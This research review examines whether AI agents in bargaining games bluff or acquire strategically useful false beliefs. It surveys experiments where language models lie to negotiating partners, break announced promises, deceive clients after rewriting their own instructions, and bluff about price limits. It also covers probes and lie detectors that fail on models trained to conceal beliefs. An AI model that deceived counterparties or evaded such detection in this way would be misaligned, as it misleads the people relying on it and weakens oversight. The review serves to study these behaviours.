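If the agents can read each other's rules, an accurate agent can also make its rule depend on the other's, as in program equilibrium. Suppose the rule is to swerve if the other driver has the same rule and go straight otherwise. Two agents with this rule get 3 each. A deluded agent gets 0 against them and a flexible one gets 1, so neither can spread.

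### Letting the other side examine a copy

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers how very capable future AI systems might give each other this kind of access. They could copy themselves and let their counterparts examine the copies until they understood what commitments were in place.

A full inspection may reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this by adapting Slantchev and Tarar's model, in which Ann offers Bob a share of some land without knowing how strong he is. With the numbers used earlier, a strong Bob expects 0.6 from war and a weak one 0.3, and Ann's low offer leads to war half the time. Bob could prove his strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also find a weak point in his defences. If an attack there would lower his payoff by 0.3 and gain Ann very little, a strong Bob would need 0.9 of the land to make the inspection worthwhile. Ann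 would rather fight than give him that much.

*Conditional disclosure* can avoid this problem. Bob's agent reveals his secrets only to an agent whose code commits it to an agreed division and to not exploiting the weak point. They might agree that Bob gets 0.65 of the land if he is strong and 0.4 if he is weak. Ann then averages 0.475 instead of 0.45. A strong Bob gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and a weak Bob gets 0.4 instead of 0.3.

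DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome that gives each player, in light of her private information, at least as much as she could expect if the others set out to punish her. Earlier work by Forges also required that nobody could gain by lying about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need this condition because players can verify what others disclose.

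DiGiovanni and Clifton also design programs that do this by running one another. Like the simulating programs described earlier, each one occasionally cooperates without checking, here with a small probability *ε*. This leaves a little room for cheating, but a cheat can gain at most

*u*((1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1)

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *ε* is 1%, the most a cheat can gain is about 2% of *u*.

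The theorem makes strong assumptions. Players can't disclose anything false, their devices bind them, they share a trusted source of random numbers, and they have already settled on the same outcome to aim for. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an idealised standard and accept that no current AI system is transparent enough to meet it. The theorem also assumes that players start from a common prior, which an agent with a built-in false estimate of its own strength doesn't share. It therefore shows how much accurate agents could achieve without distortion, but it doesn't cover what happens when an accurate agent meets a distorted one.

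Clifton gives several reasons why advanced AI systems might still fight. They may become able to start a destructive conflict before they are able to examine one another. Building a more transparent successor may take time they can't spare in a competition. Some systems may be so complex that others can learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them. He adds that a small improvement in credibility could make matters worse by encouraging threats, and that full disclosure doesn't help agents that have already made incompatible commitments.

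### Checking that the copy is genuine

All this assumes that the code Bob reads is the code that will run. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this obstacle, and nobody has shown how to overcome it for a large AI agent in a real negotiation.

Suppose Ann shows Bob a copy that never swerves and then sends a flexible agent to drive. If Bob is fooled, her agent gets 4, and if he isn't, it swerves and gets 1. This is the same bluff as before, with a copy in place of an announcement, so Bob should swerve only if he is at least three-quarters sure that the copy matches the agent driving.

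DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code and report back only what the agents have agreed to reveal. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This would protect secrets, but it wouldn't prove that the copies match the agents outside.

Computer scientists have made more progress on the narrower problem of confirming that a specific model produced a given text, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls *inference verification*. The strongest method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets Bob check the calculation without seeing the model's weights. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a system that can produce each proof in less than 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights.

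Producing these proofs is still very slow compared with running the model. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system took 147.7 seconds to prove a reply of 64 tokens, or word fragments, that had taken less than a tenth of a second to generate. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered these proofs, and concluded that using them with the most advanced models would need further research. A method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks randomly chosen parts of the calculation and cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds.

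Most of these methods also need the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The one exception in *From Models to Services* compares a model's replies with samples from a trusted reference copy, which Bob would need to have. This method typically detected altered versions about 77% of the time.

Even a perfect proof that the inspected model produced an output can't arrive before the output does. Bob has to decide whether to give way before Ann's agent acts, so a proof about that action would come too late. Proof that the inspected model wrote yesterday's message doesn't show that the same model will be driving today. These proofs would help him more in a negotiation where each offer binds the side that makes it.

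### What current methods can read

Suppose Bob is inspecting the right agent. If it is a large language model, nobody can yet read its whole decision rule from its weights, but researchers have had some success reading what such models represent as true. Their main tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to separate true statements from false ones. They often score probes by *AUROC*, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

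Probes can do very well on material like their training data but much worse on other material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction, and each scored above 0.95 on its own kind. The scores fell to about 0.55 when a model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when a prompt asked it to play a dishonest person, so that the user expected false statements. A probe trained on all the kinds of material together did well on all of them, so the information was there for the narrower probes to find. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes of a model's early layers were almost perfect on simple statements but got nearly all statements containing "not" backwards. Probes of its middle layers did much better.

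Detecting lies is harder still, partly because researchers need examples in which a model really believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to hide beliefs that appeared in their written reasoning. One model believed its user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when she asked.

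Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that use activations or the probabilities of particular answers. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. The detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told a model to lie, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on models trained to conceal something. A fourth detector, an AI judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82, but the test favoured it because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. When they corrected an error in the code behind an earlier probe, the share of deceptive answers it caught with 1% false alarms fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

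Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer questions as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested seemed to work, but the true and false answers followed different prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44. Many of the probes were partly tracking whether an answer followed instructions. A new probe, trained on examples in which the answer that followed instructions was false, scored about 0.98 in both conditions.

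### Telling a false belief from a bluff

Even that probe doesn't quite show Bob which belief the agent will act on. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role, even if the character it is playing would believe it. A high score means only that the probe can detect this contradiction.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that it is often unclear whether a prompt has made a model lie or changed what it believes. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise and thought its belief about itself had really changed. In other scenarios, the model almost always dropped its assigned character once they told it to stop role-playing.

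The most useful evidence comes from challenging models' beliefs. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave models false beliefs, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, either through a persuasive prompt or through training on invented documents. With both methods, standard truth probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. But when the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, or had another model argue with them, the models often dropped the prompted beliefs and kept most of the trained ones. Bob needs to know something similar, since a model that drops a belief under argument might also drop it when he keeps driving straight.

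Stricter probes could distinguish most of the trained-in falsehoods from real knowledge, but not the most plausible ones. This limit matters for bargaining because a useful error there might be as small as estimating one's chances at 60% instead of 50%.

Probes and pressure tests don't always agree. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses a scale on which 0 is a typical false statement and 1 is a typical true one. Training a model to imitate historical figures moved their mistaken beliefs up this scale by only 0.05, and the model defended those beliefs 14% of the time when challenged. A more thorough kind of character training moved them by 0.12, but the model defended them 62% of the time. In models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on harmful material, some false claims moved by 0.28, but the models defended their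 false claims slightly less often, at 56%.

Passing a lie detector doesn't show that an agent's beliefs are accurate. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that, in small models, probes caught a model that knew it was misbehaving but mostly missed one trained to sincerely endorse the same behaviour.

Current methods can sometimes distinguish a false belief from a bluff in the laboratory, but not reliably. How reliable they would have to be depends on the game. In Bob's game, he should swerve only if the other agent is at least 75% likely to be sincere. Suppose half of the agents that tell him they will never swerve are sincere, and his detector is right about each kind 85% of the time, roughly the best result for prompted lies. An agent it classifies as sincere is then 85% likely to be so, and Bob should swerve. Sincere agents average 3.4 and bluffers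 1.45, so the false belief is an advantage. If the detector is right only 65% of the time, the best result for Cooney and colleagues' probes on trained models, an agent it classifies as sincere is only 65% likely to be so. Bob should then go straight whatever the detector shows, which gives sincere agents 0 and bluffers 1. In this game, a better lie detector would make real delusion more advantageous unless Bob could also read the agent's decision rule.

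## Do trained AI agents bluff, or do they come to believe?

A better lie detector would help deluded agents only if training produced such agents. In experiments with language models, researchers have found plenty of bluffing, but no clear case of an agent that acquired a false belief because the belief was useful.

Older game-playing programs bluffed without any false beliefs, and a simplified hand of poker shows how. Suppose the pot holds 100, and Ann's hand is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. Only she knows which. If she bets 100 only when she has a winner, Bob always folds, and she averages 50. If she also bets 100 with half of her losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. To call, Bob must put in 100 for a one-in-three chance of winning 200, so he does equally well by calling or folding. If he calls half the time, Ann averages 150 with a winner and nothing with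 a loser, or 75 overall. This is a Nash equilibrium, and Ann bluffs in it because she knows her hand is bad.

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 for the negotiation game Diplomacy, used a planning system to choose moves and a language model to write messages that fitted them. It could break a promise when the planner later found a better move, without misjudging its position. In most language-model agents, the same weights estimate the odds, choose the action and write the message, so it is harder to tell whether training has changed the estimates, the choices or the messages.

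### Messages that mislead only when it matters

A model that is bluffing should mislead others less when a false message can't achieve anything. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In one version, the model made its choice and then sent a message to the other player, who chose last. In the second version, the other player had already chosen, so the message couldn't affect their choice. Each model played each version 144 times.

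Across the eight models, messages misstated the model's own choice in 217 of 1,152 games when the message could influence the other player, and in 50 of 1,152 when it couldn't. Seven of the models misstated their choice less often when the message had no influence, and the eighth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, never misstated its choice in either version. If the misstatements were only mistakes about what the model had chosen, they would have been about equally common in both versions.

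Confusion may still explain some cases. The models sent 172 false messages in Stag Hunt, where both players do best by coordinating and a false message has little obvious use. A reminder that lying is morally wrong reduced the number of false messages in Matching Pennies from 217 to 108.

### Bargainers that did better by knowing less

Bargaining gives an agent more ways to use or misuse what it knows. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so a deal was always possible. In each round, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded halfway between the two. If they had no deal after six rounds, both got nothing.

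Five models each played both roles in 320 trials, 80 for each of four conditions: both sides knew the other's limit, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or neither did. An uninformed agent knew only the range from which the experimenters had drawn its opponent's limit. Based on economic theory, Miceli-Barone and colleagues expected the informed side to take most of the surplus, the gap between the two limits. The informed side could, for example, make a firm offer just good enough for the other side to accept.

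The uninformed side took more in every case:

| Model | Buyer's share when both know | Buyer's share when only the seller knows | Seller's share when both know | Seller's share when only the buyer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 48% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 44% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 46% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 43% | 64% |

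When neither side knew the other's limit, the buyer's share ranged from 40% for Qwen3.5-9B to 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent's share fell in all twenty comparisons where it learned its opponent's limit and the opponent's knowledge stayed the same. For Qwen3.5-9B as a buyer facing an informed seller, the drop was only two percentage points. Failed negotiations can't explain the lower shares, because at least 97.5% of trials in every condition ended in a deal.

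Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to *anchoring*, the pull an opening offer has on the final price. The uninformed side opens with an ambitious offer, and the informed side concedes towards it. To see how this could work, suppose the seller of a bag of rice will take 1.65 dollars and the buyer will pay 2.55. An uninformed buyer knows only that the seller's limit lies between 1.20 and 2.10, and an uninformed seller knows only that the buyer's lies between 2.10 and 3.00. Each side opens with the most ambitious price the other might accept, and they meet halfway.

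| Who knows the other's limit | Buyer opens at | Seller opens at | Price | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.65 | 2.55 | 2.10 | 50% |
| Only the seller | 1.20 | 2.55 | 1.875 | 75% |
| Only the buyer | 1.65 | 3.00 | 2.325 | 25% |
| Neither | 1.20 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 50% |

This exaggerates the effect but gets the direction right. Knowing the buyer's limit stops the seller from asking for more than 2.55, while an ignorant seller asks for 3.00. Nobody in the example has a false belief, since the uninformed agents' ranges are correct.

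Schelling's condition that the other side must recognise a player's ignorance held in one sense. The instructions told the informed agent that its opponent did not know its exact limit, and gave the range the opponent had in mind. But every version of the experiment included this information, so the results can't show whether recognition made a difference, which the Copenhagen experiment with people could show. Schelling's buyer on a ship gained because no message could reach him, but these uninformed agents received every message and offer, so their ignorance did not work in the way he described.

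The informed agents' losses look more like poor bargaining than a strategic handicap. The instructions did not tell the uninformed side that its opponent knew its limit, so an informed seller could have asked for 3.00 just as an uninformed one would. Neyman's argument implies that secret knowledge shouldn't hurt a player in equilibrium. Better negotiators, or agents trained for longer, might therefore lose nothing by being informed.

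The informed agents also misled their opponents, without much success. A separate model, GPT-5.2, rated their honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie about the agent's limit, 1 is a misleading claim and 2 is keeping quiet. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. The uninformed agents' trust in what they heard was rated slightly above the midpoint. In one passage of the paper, the lopsided prices are attributed to this trust, but trust would have helped the informed side, and the uninformed side got the larger share. Elsewhere in the paper, Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the informed side's claims weren't credible enough to move the price, while an opening figure that came with no claim escaped scrutiny.

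Claude Opus 4.7 bluffed in one trial in which neither side knew the other's limit. It could sell a loaf of bread for as little as $1.32, but it told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold at that price. In notes that the buyer never saw, it described the $2.30 as a way to signal that they were close to a deal. Its true limit was in its instructions throughout, and nothing in the notes suggests that the model had lost track of it.

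### What training for profit changed

Those five models had no extra training for this task. In a second set of experiments, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in its more successful attempts. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, with no separate bonus for honesty or penalty for lying.

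They used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, and first trained one side against an untrained opponent. The table compares each trained agent with the original model when only the trained side knew the other's limit. Prices and earnings are fractions of the surplus.

| Trained side and method | Change in price | Change in its earnings | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
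| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

The seller trained with CISPO raised its price the most but gained the least, because its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower. When it sold, its average price was slightly above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer went from earning 63% of the surplus to losing about 3%, although its instructions said it could always buy elsewhere at its limit.

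Training did reduce honesty, but the effect varied with the training method. After the buyer was trained with CISPO, the untrained sellers' honesty scores also fell by about 0.1, so some of the change came from something other than the buyer's new weights. The GRPO result was cleaner, because only one of four such checks on the untrained side showed a significant shift. Removing a step that converted rewards into ranks halved the loss of honesty under CISPO, from 0.36 to 0.18, but most of the loss remained under GRPO.

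Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a single set of weights to play both roles against itself. The resulting split favoured the seller rather than being even, and fewer deals closed. When only the buyer was informed, the two sides together captured 90% of the available surplus before CISPO training and 83% after it. When neither side was informed, their combined share fell by 8 percentage points if both sides had this training, and by 14 if a trained seller faced an untrained buyer. One aggressive side was therefore enough to waste part of the surplus.

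The experiment didn't measure what the trained agents believed about their opponents' limits, so we can't tell whether this was overconfidence. Their words hardly changed. For example, one trained seller wrote that it was looking for a fair price while asking $7.00 for salt that the buyer valued at $6.17. An agent could make that demand because it overestimated what the buyer would pay, because it had come to value high prices for their own sake, or because it had learned a rule of asking for more. All three would earn the same reward, so selecting for reward can't favour one over another, just as profit alone couldn't distinguish Ann's mistake about demand from a love of selling.

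Training did make agents more trusting in some conditions. When neither side knew the other's limit, trained buyers scored about 0.11 higher for credulity, and the increase recurred in around ten training runs. This trust seems unlikely to be a useful false belief, because a buyer who trusts a seller's claims should pay more. The score is also based on the wording of messages, so it may reflect politeness rather than trust.

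### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

Agents can also adapt without changes to their weights. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two language models compete for a client's contract, and the client sees only their messages. Typically neither bidder can do the job as specified. For example, when a client wants a website within 14 days for 5,000 dollars, one bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the other can meet the deadline but needs at least 6,500 dollars. After a session of five rounds, an agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. An auditing model compares each of the agent's statements with the agent's true abilities.

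From the start, and without explicit permission to deceive, each of the six models made at least one false claim to the client in 84% to 94% of sessions. After revising its instructions, GPT-5 won 48% of contracts, up from 6%, and the share of its turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Part of the increase in wins may have come from longer exchanges, which may help a bidder persuade the client. The figures for unrevised agents are the same as those Ying and colleagues report for bidders who could make only a single proposal.

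The experiment also steered some agents through the revision prompt. One version told them to win at all costs, another told them not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, and a neutral one gave no such guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract under the prompt not to lie. But it and Kimi K2 still averaged more than five false claims a session under that prompt, compared with fewer than four under the neutral one, though they made them in fewer turns. Strategies steered towards deception transferred better to new contracts. Qwen3-Max won all nine unfamiliar scenarios with such a strategy, and 67% with one steered towards honesty.

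Afterwards, the agents judged whether their own statements had been deceptive. Under neutral and honest revision, they admitted every deception the auditor had found, a *recall* of 1.00. This suggests that they were bluffing, as do their written plans. In those plans, Gemini explicitly chose to deceive in 80% of turns under neutral revision. Under deceptive steering, recall fell to 0.67 for Gemini and 0.70 for Qwen. Ying and colleagues describe this as rationalisation that can grow into self-deception.

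The evidence doesn't support the second label. An agent just told to win at all costs may keep deceiving when asked about its conduct. It may also be using a narrower definition of deception. Kimi, for instance, admitted giving misleading information but called it bluffing and described it as normal in bargaining. Either explanation would lower recall without any change in what the agent believes about its costs or deadlines, which were in its instructions throughout.

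A bidder that truly believed it could finish in 14 days might also take another job starting on day 15, or accept a heavy penalty for lateness. The experiment gave agents no such choices. It also covered only three models and ten scenarios at this stage, with a single revision of the instructions. That is too little for a self-serving error to spread by outcompeting accuracy, and Ying and colleagues' description of deception as "evolutionarily stable" goes beyond what their experiment showed. To test stability in the usual sense, they would have to introduce a few honest agents into a deceptive population and see whether honesty spreads.

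### Promises broken without comment

An agent that doesn't mention its deception may still know about it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced an action, then let them choose privately. In one of the six games, diners who will split the bill equally choose between a cheap dish and an expensive one. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates from 29% for the smallest Qwen model to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 73% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group, and 38% of the opportunities to gain by harming it.

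A judging model assessed the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and found that most of it showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflection. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and the announcement was in the model's context each time, so a model could have left the promise out of its explanation without believing that it had never existed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see unwritten reasoning, and suggest also probing the models' internal states.

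The models hadn't chosen these promises either, since the experimenters assigned them. The study therefore shows how readily models abandon a statement made in their name, which matters to anyone who relies on their announcements. It is weaker evidence about whether they would choose to bluff.

### What agents report in private

Asking agents for their beliefs in private removes one reason to bluff. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, did this with 21 models in 8,718 games of Among Us, in which one or two secret impostors try to kill the rest of the crew without getting caught. Before and after each meeting, each model stated how likely every other player was to be an impostor. For 11 of the models, Mirakhor also recorded the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" when asked directly whether each player was an impostor.

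In games between different models, the crew members' stated probabilities were well *calibrated*, meaning that players they rated 70% likely to be impostors were impostors about 70% of the time. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual rates was less than two percentage points for every model. Competition had apparently not made these agents badly overconfident about who was guilty. This test is easy to pass, though, because an agent that knew nothing about the players and always gave the average rate would have a gap of only about two points.

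The results were worse when models played against copies of themselves, with gaps of 5 to 11 points for stated probabilities and 22 to 42 points for the yes-or-no measure. Mirakhor attributes this to smaller samples, but each crew model contributed up to 9,000 predictions to this part, and chance alone should not produce gaps of 22 points or more in samples that large.

More importantly, these figures cover the crew, who want to find the truth, and leave out the impostors, who want to hide it. The game software supplied most of the impostors' lies. Without help, impostors often confessed or said nothing useful, so the software gave each one a false alibi and a short menu of other lies, along with a private record of the killing. The impostors were therefore bluffing by design, and they did it badly. In games against copies of themselves, all 21 models left the crew more suspicious of the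 impostor after a meeting than before it. Impostors won by killing and surviving, and their ratings correlated only weakly with how well they lowered suspicion (0.22).

When bluffs fail, real obstinacy may work better than pretended obstinacy, as Schelling pointed out. An impostor that sincerely believed it was innocent might give itself away less, but it would have no reason to kill anyone. This illustrates how a false belief that helps one part of a strategy can ruin the rest.

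Debates provide better evidence of overconfidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models privately rate their chances of winning policy debates against each other. The average estimate rose from 72.9% at the start to 83% by the last round, although two accurate debaters' estimates would average 50%. In the land dispute described earlier, where each side lost 0.1 by fighting, a deal was possible only if the two sides' estimates added up to no more than 1.2. The estimates of two debaters who both started at the average would add up to 1.46.

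Since the ratings were private, the debaters weren't trying to intimidate anyone. But this confidence also brought no strategic benefit in the debates, because opponents never saw the ratings. It may be a general habit of language models that appears in competition but isn't caused by it. The debaters also didn't have to stake anything on their estimates.

### False models that experience can't correct

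*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how a false belief could survive an agent's training. Like the firm owners who misjudged the slope of demand, the agent in this theory learns from experience but has a misspecified model.

In the main example, an agent can act honestly and earn 10, or deceive and either earn 100 if it succeeds or lose 100 if caught. Deception pays only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, so that deceiving loses 60 on average, but the agent can't conceive of any chance above 10%. After many failures, it settles on 10%, the closest it can get to the truth. It therefore expects to earn 80 from deception and keeps deceiving. An agent that can only conceive of chances above 90% stays honest even if nobody is watching. An agent that can conceive of chances from 10% to 60% gives up deception after trying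 it enough times, because experience pushes its estimate towards 60%.

A second example shows that an agent's own behaviour can keep it from seeing evidence that would correct a false belief. Suppose users approve of flattering answers 60% of the time and honest ones 70% of the time, but the agent wrongly assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it starts by flattering users, it sees 60% approval and infers that honesty would get only 40%, so it never tries honesty. If it starts by being honest, it sees 70%, infers that flattery would get 30%, and stays honest. If both rates are below 50%, whichever kind of answer it has been giving looks worse than the alternative, so it keeps switching between them.

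Xu and colleagues tested the first example on six language models. Agents whose instructions made them overconfident deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, while pessimistic agents almost never did. Each agent ran for 50 steps and could see its ten most recent results. But the false beliefs came from the instructions, and the experiment did not update the models' weights. The models may just have been following their instructions. The experiment shows that a belief supplied this way can persist despite contrary evidence, but not that training would create it.

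Ordinary reinforcement learning also partly protects against such traps. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment, training compared 16 attempts at each negotiation and reinforced the ones that earned more. If some attempts are honest and others deceptive, training reinforces whichever approach earns more, without the agent having to infer anything about the option it didn't take. An agent is more likely to stay trapped when it has stopped trying alternatives, or when it learns by planning with a faulty model of the world.

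These examples also have no opponent who responds to what the agent believes. The chance of getting caught is the same whatever the agent believes, so a false belief only lowers its payoff, and an agent that knew the truth would outcompete it. A false belief could help if others responded to it. Someone who knew that the agent couldn't take a threat seriously might stop making threats, as Schelling's racketeer does when he can't reach the shopkeeper. A test of whether strategic pressure creates false beliefs would need both training that could make a false belief persist and opponents whose responses reward it.

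### An experiment that could tell them apart

Such a test could use the land dispute. Suppose two evenly matched agents are dividing land worth 1, and a fight costs each of them 0.1. After training, one of them insists it would win 70% of the time. The experimenters then give it two choices that its opponent will never hear about. In the first, it can pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the agent wins a simulated fight. In the second, it can take a final offer of 0.45 or fight.

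| What lies behind the claim of 70% | Buys the ticket at 0.6? | Takes the final offer of 0.45? |
|---|---|---|
| A bluff | No | Yes |
| A false belief | Yes | No |
| Accurate beliefs and a fixed rule to refuse low offers | No | No |

An agent that knows its chance is 50% expects to lose 0.1 on the ticket and to get only 0.4 from a fight. An agent that believes its chance is 70% expects to gain 0.1 on the ticket and to get 0.6 from a fight. Both choices are needed, because the final offer alone can't distinguish a false belief from a fixed rule, and the ticket alone can't distinguish a fixed rule from a bluff. The choices shouldn't appear in training, or the agent could learn the right answers to them separately.

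To find out whether strategic pressure caused the belief, the experimenters would have to train three groups of agents from the same starting model. Before responding, opponents would see an agent's private estimate in the first group, only its messages in the second, and its whole decision rule in the third. If the theory is right, false beliefs should grow mainly in the first group, bluffs in the second, and fixed rules in the third. Similar overconfidence in all three would suggest a general habit, like the one the debaters may have. The experimenters could then use probes, and try to argue the agent out of its estimate, to check whether its internal states agree with its choices.

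A language model might also fit no row of the table. It could act on an estimate of 70% whenever it is negotiating and on 50% whenever it is buying tickets, without connecting the two. It would then refuse both the ticket and the offer, like an agent with a fixed rule. The difference would hardly matter to an opponent, but the agent's owner would avoid the main disadvantage of a false belief, which is the harm it does to other decisions.

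## Why agents might race to commit before they learn about each other

In most of the games so far, the rules decided which player committed first and which responded. When both can commit, each would rather go first. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that this could push advanced AI systems to commit before they know enough to do so safely.

His argument is about agents he calls *consequentialists*, which choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how they came to face those options. Suppose Ann and Bob each send such an agent to play Chicken. If Ann's agent learns that Bob's has committed to going straight, it will swerve, because a crash would be worse. It will do so even if Bob's agent committed purely to exploit this response. Bob's agent can foresee this, so it gains by committing before it learns anything about Ann's. Ann's agent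 can reason the same way, so each wants to commit early and to avoid learning about the other until it has.

Whether an agent counts as committing first depends on whether it already knew of the other's commitment when it chose, not on which agent acted earlier. It could learn of that commitment by reading the other's code or by working out what such an agent would do. Thinking carefully about a rival can therefore leave an agent worse off. If Ann's agent thinks long enough to predict that Bob's will commit, it will give way, so it would have done better to commit before thinking about Bob's. The agents would jointly benefit from learning more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Kokotajlo adds that adopting updatelessness, which means following the policy that looked best before some information arrived, is like making many commitments at once.

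He gives an example of two AI systems that think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Because they define bullying slightly differently, they end up in all-out war when they meet years later. One might define it as demanding more than the *Nash bargaining solution* would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other might use the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get.

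Suppose the systems are dividing 100 acres, and Ann's can use all of them but Bob's can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each 50 acres, because that maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of what it can use, here two thirds, which is about 67 acres for Ann's and 33 for Bob's. If Ann's system asks for 67 acres and Bob's asks for 50, the demands total 117 acres and each system treats the other as a bully. If each had used the other's solution, they would have asked for only 83 acres together.

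A delay in verification can have the same effect. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may bind their successors before discovering that the demands are incompatible.

### The race in Chicken

Suppose each driver can commit to going straight, but must decide before seeing whether the other has committed. A driver who doesn't commit then learns whether the other did. If the other did, she swerves and gets 1. If neither committed, they play ordinary Chicken and randomise, for an expected payoff of 2 each.

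| | Bob commits | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ann commits | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann waits | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken, played one step earlier. If Bob commits with probability *c*, committing earns Ann 4(1 − *c*) and waiting earns her *c* + 2(1 − *c*), or 2 − *c*. These are equal when *c* is 2/3, so in the equilibrium where both drivers use the same strategy, each commits with probability 2/3 and expects 4/3, down from 2. They crash if both commit (probability 4/9) or if neither commits and both then go straight (1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36). The total probability of a crash is 17/36, or about 47%, up from 25%.

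There are also equilibria in which one driver always commits and the other always waits, but strangers have no obvious way to decide who does which. The drivers would still race even if two drivers who both waited could always agree to swerve and get 3 each. Each would then commit half the time and expect 2, a third less than the 3 they could have had. They would have no reason to race if neither could ever see the other's commitments, because committing would then be no different from deciding to go straight.

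Agents that judge each other accurately become more careful as the stakes rise. If a crash were worth −100 instead of 0, each driver would commit only about 1% of the time and expect a payoff of 2.96. The race is most dangerous for drivers who misjudge how likely the other is to have committed.

### Certainty that the other will yield

With the original payoffs, Ann should commit whenever she thinks the chance that Bob has committed is below two thirds. If she is certain that he will give way, she will go straight without needing a contract, a delegate or published code to bind her, and she has no reason to check what he has done. An AI agent could acquire this certainty in training, long before it meets its rival, and so be set on going straight while the rival is still deciding whether to bind itself. As before, the belief wins a concession only if the rival learns of it in time to respond.

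A driver with this belief always goes straight, however bad a crash would be, whereas one who knows the risk commits only some of the time. If others can recognise this belief, it will spread, as it did among the agents that could read each other's beliefs. The payoffs are the same as in the race, with deluded drivers replacing those who commit, so two-thirds of the population ends up deluded and 47% of meetings end in a crash.

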